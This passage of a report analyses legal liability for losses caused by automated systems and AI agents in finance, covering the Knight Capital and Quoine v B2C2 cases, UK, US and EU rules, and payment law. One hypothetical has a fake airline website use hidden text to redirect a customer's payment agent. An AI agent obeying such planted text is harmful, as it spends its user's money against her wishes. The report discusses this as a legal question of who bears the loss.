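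Strict liability avoids arguments about foreseeability, intent and reasonable care, but customers would still have to distinguish losses caused by the agent's mistakes from losses caused by ordinary falls in the market. This is harder for a bad investment than for a payment to the wrong account, where the mistake is easy to identify. Strict liability might also discourage firms from using agents that would benefit customers, because the firm would bear all the losses and keep only some of the gains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that new liability rules can neglect moral responsibility. A firm that treats compensation as a business cost may never ask whether it should have used the agent.

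*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate on blockchains, would first make an agent's creator or operator liable, and later rely more on compulsory insurance and on collateral that the agent posts. It treats operators' tight control of their agents as a drawback of liability, but in finance such control is largely the purpose of liability. Collateral is an expensive way to cover rare losses. If tying up £9m costs the manager 3% a year in lost returns, it pays £270,000 to cover an expected loss of £36,000.

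Insurance is cheaper because many firms share the cost of rare losses. It can also reward precautions, since an insurer that understood the risk could charge a manager with the block about £144,000 a year less than one without it. But insurers have almost no public record of losses caused by agents to base premiums on. Shared models are another risk for them. An insurer covering 100 managers like this one, all with the block, should expect a £9m claim about every two and a half years if the losses are independent. If all 100 use the same agent and one fault affects them all, it could face £900m of claims at once.

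Strict liability with compulsory insurance still looks like the best of these rules for ordinary customers, because they can't inspect the agent or prove carelessness. A negligence rule is easier to defend between two companies that each set up their own agents, since both could have taken precautions.

Private firms are already reacting to the uncertainty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, and that one developer has warned investors it may face claims even when a customer configured the agent. It also predicts that some insurers and lenders will refuse to deal with firms that cannot show who is legally responsible for what their agents do. Refusals like these could help where liability rules cannot make an owner pay because nobody can find them, since a bank can block an agent until an insured firm accepts liability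 for its acts.

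## What courts, regulators and statutes have decided about automated losses

Courts and regulators have ruled on only a few automated losses, and most of those involved conventional software. No firm in the best-known cases escaped responsibility by blaming its software. The law is much less clear about which people inside a firm must answer for a loss and who pays when the software acts for the customer.

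### Fines for missing controls

The SEC penalised Knight Capital in 2013 under the 2010 market access rule, over faulty trades that had cost the firm more than $460m. Courthouse News reported that this was the first enforcement action under the rule, which requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks, including those of automated systems. Knight's offence was lacking these controls, so it would have been in breach even if the old code on its server had never run. The rule therefore comes close to prohibiting premature autonomy itself.

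By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5bn of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15bn of shares it did not own in 74 others. Knight and its shareholders bore the loss on these positions, and the $12m penalty added less than 3% to it.

The SEC also criticised Knight for reviewing its controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if its order router malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive had not certified in 2012 that the controls complied with the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it starts to behave abnormally.

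Because Knight settled, no court decided how much control is reasonable. The order was against only the firm, so it also left open whether any executive should have been held responsible for the missing controls.

The SEC's case against the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, settled in January 2025, concerned investment models that staff could alter without permission. Employees had noticed the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and some clients' funds did worse as a result. Two Sigma repaid $165m to the affected funds and paid $90m in penalties. The SEC found that the firm had breached its duties to clients and failed to supervise the employee. A person tampered with these models, so the case does not establish who would be liable if a model changed by itself.

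Two Sigma's position was worse because its staff had known about the problem for more than four years. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that such cases can discourage firms from looking for faults, because a firm that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself and could plead ignorance if it monitored less. The market access rule largely avoids this problem, because the SEC had to prove only that Knight lacked adequate controls, not that its managers knew about the old code.

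### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether a contract between two programs could be void because of a mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an oversight during changes to its systems stopped its program from posting new orders, and few offers remained on the exchange. Quoine's software then wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade were short of collateral, and automatically exchanged their bitcoin for ether at the best price available.

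That price came from the trading firm B2C2, whose program offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate, whenever it lacked market data. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed trades were final, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers would never knowingly have paid such a price. Under the law of mistake, that defence depends largely on what the other side knew. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at the state of mind of the programmer who had written B2C2's software. It asked whether he had set the price expecting that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to profit from that mistake. The majority found that he had not, because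 he had set the price to protect B2C2 if its data failed. Quoine had therefore broken its contract and had to pay damages, to be assessed later, while the two customers kept their bitcoin.

One of the five judges, Lord Mance, disagreed. He would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

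The majority's test suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because the programmer's intentions are a fair guide to each trade. It is much harder to apply to an AI agent that works out its own prices. The vendor's engineers may never have thought about ether, and the trader may have told the agent to make a profit without considering a data failure.

The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only in countries that enact it, sets a different rule. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A court could apply this rule to an AI agent without finding out what any programmer was thinking. In a case like Quoine's, it would have to decide whether a firm ought to notice when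 its own program sells something for 250 times the market price.

### False claims about software, and by software

The dispute between the investment firm Tyndaris and its client VWM could have produced the first judgment on losses by an AI-run investment account. Tyndaris used a system called K1, which analysed news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predict American share prices. K1 began trading VWM's money in late 2017 and lost more than $20m in one day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued in London for about $3m in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23m, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do.

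VWM complained mainly about what people had told it, so it could rely on the ordinary law of misrepresentation without having to explain why K1 made any particular trade. The case never produced a judgment on these claims, so it remains undecided how thoroughly a manager must test a system before recommending it to a client, and whether the client has any claim if the manager describes the system accurately and it still trades badly.

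*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is not a finance case, but it is the clearest ruling on a firm's chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said the discount could not be claimed after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

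Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It did not have to decide whether a prominent warning that the chatbot made mistakes would have protected the airline.

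Reed and colleagues describe a similar defence by the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and held that an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for acting on its output.

A bank whose chatbot misstated the terms of a savings account would probably be held liable, as Air Canada was. A saver who gets the same wrong answer from a general-purpose chatbot is in a weaker position. According to an article on the FCA's evidence, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that tools which give general information rather than individual recommendations currently fall outside financial regulation. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor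 practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on such a tool's advice.

### "Reasonable steps" for senior managers

None of these cases settled which individual should answer for an automated loss. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament introduced after the financial crisis of 2008, is an attempt to do that in advance. Each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if it proves that:

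- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

The previous section's invented savings plan lost £9m because nobody limited its total exposure to AI spending. The obvious person to hold responsible is the investment manager's head of investments. She would have a good defence if she had asked for a monthly report on total exposure and acted on it, even if customers still lost money, but a weak one if she had simply accepted the vendor's assurance that the agent diversified automatically.

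A case that did not involve AI supports this reading. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. He had accepted too easily the supplier's assurance that it was ready. A senior manager who accepts an AI vendor's test results without question takes a similar risk.

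The manager responsible for an AI agent can be hard to identify. In the first section's example, the treasurer set the agent's goal, the IT department disabled a check, and a third manager may have bought the software. Each could point to a statement of responsibilities that does not mention the agent. A firm can prevent this by naming one senior manager as responsible for each agent before it goes live.

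The firm's own duties look stricter, because many of the FCA's rules require it to achieve particular results for customers. Reed and colleagues argue that these duties are less strict in practice. A firm that follows a regulator's guidance can often expect leniency if something still goes wrong. Heavy penalties for isolated failures are also hard to justify, because even good controls can only reduce risk. They describe the resulting standard as something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but short of a guarantee.

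### The Treasury Committee's criticism and the FCA's response

Senior managers cannot take reasonable steps to control a system they don't understand at all, but few could follow a language model's calculations. In its report of 20 January 2026, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how well senior managers must understand the AI systems they oversee and how consumer protection rules apply to AI. The report accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach that was not doing enough to protect consumers or markets. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee also wanted stress tests for market shocks that AI might trigger.

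The regulators declined to write rules specific to AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, their position is that existing rules already cover it, including the senior managers regime, the PRA's principles on model risk, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But the FCA agreed in March to publish examples of good and poor practice (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026).

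The examples appeared on 19 October, with 20 short case studies. They met the committee's deadline but only partly answered its question about senior managers. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that good practice is for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and to seek information and expertise where they need it. This mostly restates the legal test. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, and he seems to be right about this.

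The examples of poor practice are more useful. Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. Staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability. A senior manager who lets this happen now will find it harder to claim she took reasonable steps.

Lawyers largely agree on the document's legal status. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says it creates no new expectations, but still advises firms to compare their policies with it and to be ready to explain who oversees each model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable. In November the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England proposed guidance on cyber risk that would also add no rules, but A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) expects it to shape how supervisors judge whether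 senior managers took reasonable steps.

The FCA has not asked for new powers. Its most practical plan may be to make firms report significant AI failures and near-misses as well as other major incidents. Loss reports leave out near-misses, so the new reports could eventually show how often agents go wrong. The FCA and the Bank of England published their fourth AI survey on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The results describe those firms rather than the whole sector, but they suggest that most agents in use still support a human decision-maker who can be questioned.

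### American guidance on models

American bank regulators, by contrast, now give banks less guidance on the newest systems. From 2011 their main guidance on model risk was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A footnote limits the new guidance to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

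The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. For the systems described in earlier sections, this means roughly:

| System | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Model that scores loan applicants | Yes |
| Machine-learning model that flags suspicious payments | Yes |
| Language model that summarises loan files | No, because it is generative |
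| Agent that moves a company's cash | No, because it is agentic |
| Order router like Knight's, if a bank used one | Probably not, because it follows fixed rules |

The boundary will be hard to apply where systems work together. If a treasury agent uses a statistical model to forecast next week's cash needs, the guidance covers the forecast but not the agent that spends money based on it.

The checks that the guidance recommends for the models it does cover would also suit agents. Independent experts with enough standing to force changes should challenge a model's design, which the agencies call "effective challenge". A bank should normally test a model before first using it, compare its results with actual outcomes, and consider how several models might fail together. Even if a vendor will not reveal its code or data, the bank should find out how its model works and monitor it.

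The guidance is not compulsory. The agencies say that failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in assets.

According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to generative and agentic AI, and the agencies plan to request information on how banks use these systems. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that banks are left to work out the details of agentic AI for themselves. This could matter in court, because a customer who sues a bank for negligence cannot cite a regulator's list of checks for agents.

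### European law and purely financial losses

The European Union has written more law about AI than Britain or the United States, but little of it would help someone whose only loss is financial.

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. In finance, these are mainly systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Trading systems, treasury agents and fraud detection are not classed as high-risk. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

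Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a bank that uses such a system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, and suspend it if the bank has reason to think it poses a risk. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties to have safeguards rather than to prevent harm. The Act also does not give a rejected borrower a general right to compensation.

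A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made compensation claims easier. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Customers still have to rely on national rules about fault and proof.

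The new Product Liability Directive did become law, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. But it compensates individuals only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work, so it does not cover purely financial loss. A saver who loses £300 because an investment agent chose badly has no claim under the directive, though she may have one in contract or under national law.

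The exclusion may be less clear for digital assets. If a faulty agent deleted the only copy of the key to someone's cryptocurrency wallet, the owner could argue that the manufacturer must pay for the lost coins, because the key is data and the directive covers material losses that result from the destruction of data. The argument would be much weaker if the agent sent the coins to the wrong address, because no data would have been destroyed. No court has yet had to decide whether this distinction holds.

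### Payments by a customer's own agent

In the cases so far, the firm chose the software. The law is least settled when a customer tells her own AI agent to spend her money. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (2026) that this kind of commerce requires "a fundamentally new approach".

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, who bears the loss from a payment depends largely on whether it was "authorised", meaning that the customer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next working day, though she may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent with her security details. If she did consent, she usually bears the loss.

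Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon in the first week of May for no more than £300, and lets it pay from her bank account. The likely answers under British rules are:

| What goes wrong | Was the payment authorised? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books the second week of May for £280 | Probably | The customer, unless the airline or the agent's provider will refund her |
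| The agent pays £900 | Disputed | The customer or the bank |
| A fake airline's website tricks the agent into paying £280 | Disputed | The customer or the banks |
| A criminal steals the agent's login and sends himself £280 | No | The bank, apart from up to £35, unless she was grossly negligent |

The £900 payment is hard to classify because the customer agreed to let the agent pay, but not to pay that much. Her bank could argue that it received consent in the agreed form, because the agent used the login she had given it. The bank knew nothing about the £300 limit. She could argue that allowing a payment of up to £300 is not consent to one of £900.

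If a human assistant had overspent, a court would ask whether the customer had led the bank to believe the assistant could spend £900. But if software is legally only a tool, as DeMott argues, a payment by the customer's AI agent looks like her own payment. The same argument that makes a bank responsible for its own software would here count against the customer.

Her position would be much stronger if she had registered the £300 limit with the bank. The bank would then have known the terms of her consent and could have blocked the £900 payment at almost no cost.

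Under existing refund rules, a customer who pays by direct debit or card without agreeing an exact amount in advance can sometimes reclaim a payment within eight weeks if it was more than she could reasonably have expected. This may not protect her here, because the agent saw and accepted the exact price at the checkout.

The fake airline raises a different problem. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The rules are designed for cases where a criminal deceives a person. If hidden text on a website redirects an agent, the customer may not know about it until the money has gone. A court could treat the payment as unauthorised or as a scam against the customer through her agent, either of which would get her a refund, or as her own bad purchase,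 which would not.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) suggests that a bank's duty to check a payment depends on who gives the instruction. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 abroad. The court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instructions, even if someone has deceived the customer. But if the instructions come from a customer's agent, and the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the agent is defrauding the customer, it must check before it pays. The judges had dishonest people in mind, such as a director who steals from a company. It is an open question whether the same duty applies when a criminal has hijacked a customer's software.

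American law may protect the customer less. Under federal rules on consumers' electronic payments, a transfer is not "unauthorized" if the consumer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If an AI agent counts as such a person, she must pay for the $900 flight. If it is only a tool, she arguably made the payment herself, with the same result. She has a better case for a refund if a criminal hijacked the agent, because she never gave the criminal access.

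These rules protect only consumers. If a company's treasury agent sends money to the wrong place, the company is usually bound by the payment as long as its American bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The company would need to prevent such a payment itself or recover the money from the recipient.

The FCA plans to develop a framework for these payments with the industry, other regulators and AI companies. The Paypers reports that the framework will cover how to identify an agent, what authority a customer has delegated to it, who is accountable, and how the agent carries out transactions. A standard way to record delegated authority would resolve many disputes like the one over the £900 flight, because the bank could see the customer's limit before it paid.

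It would still not settle whether a bank that refunds the customer can recover the money from the agent's provider. If the provider is a regulated firm that starts payments directly from customers' bank accounts, existing law lets the bank reclaim the money when that firm was responsible for the unauthorised payment. If the agent instead types the customer's card number into an airline's website, its provider may not be regulated, and the bank may have no contract with it.
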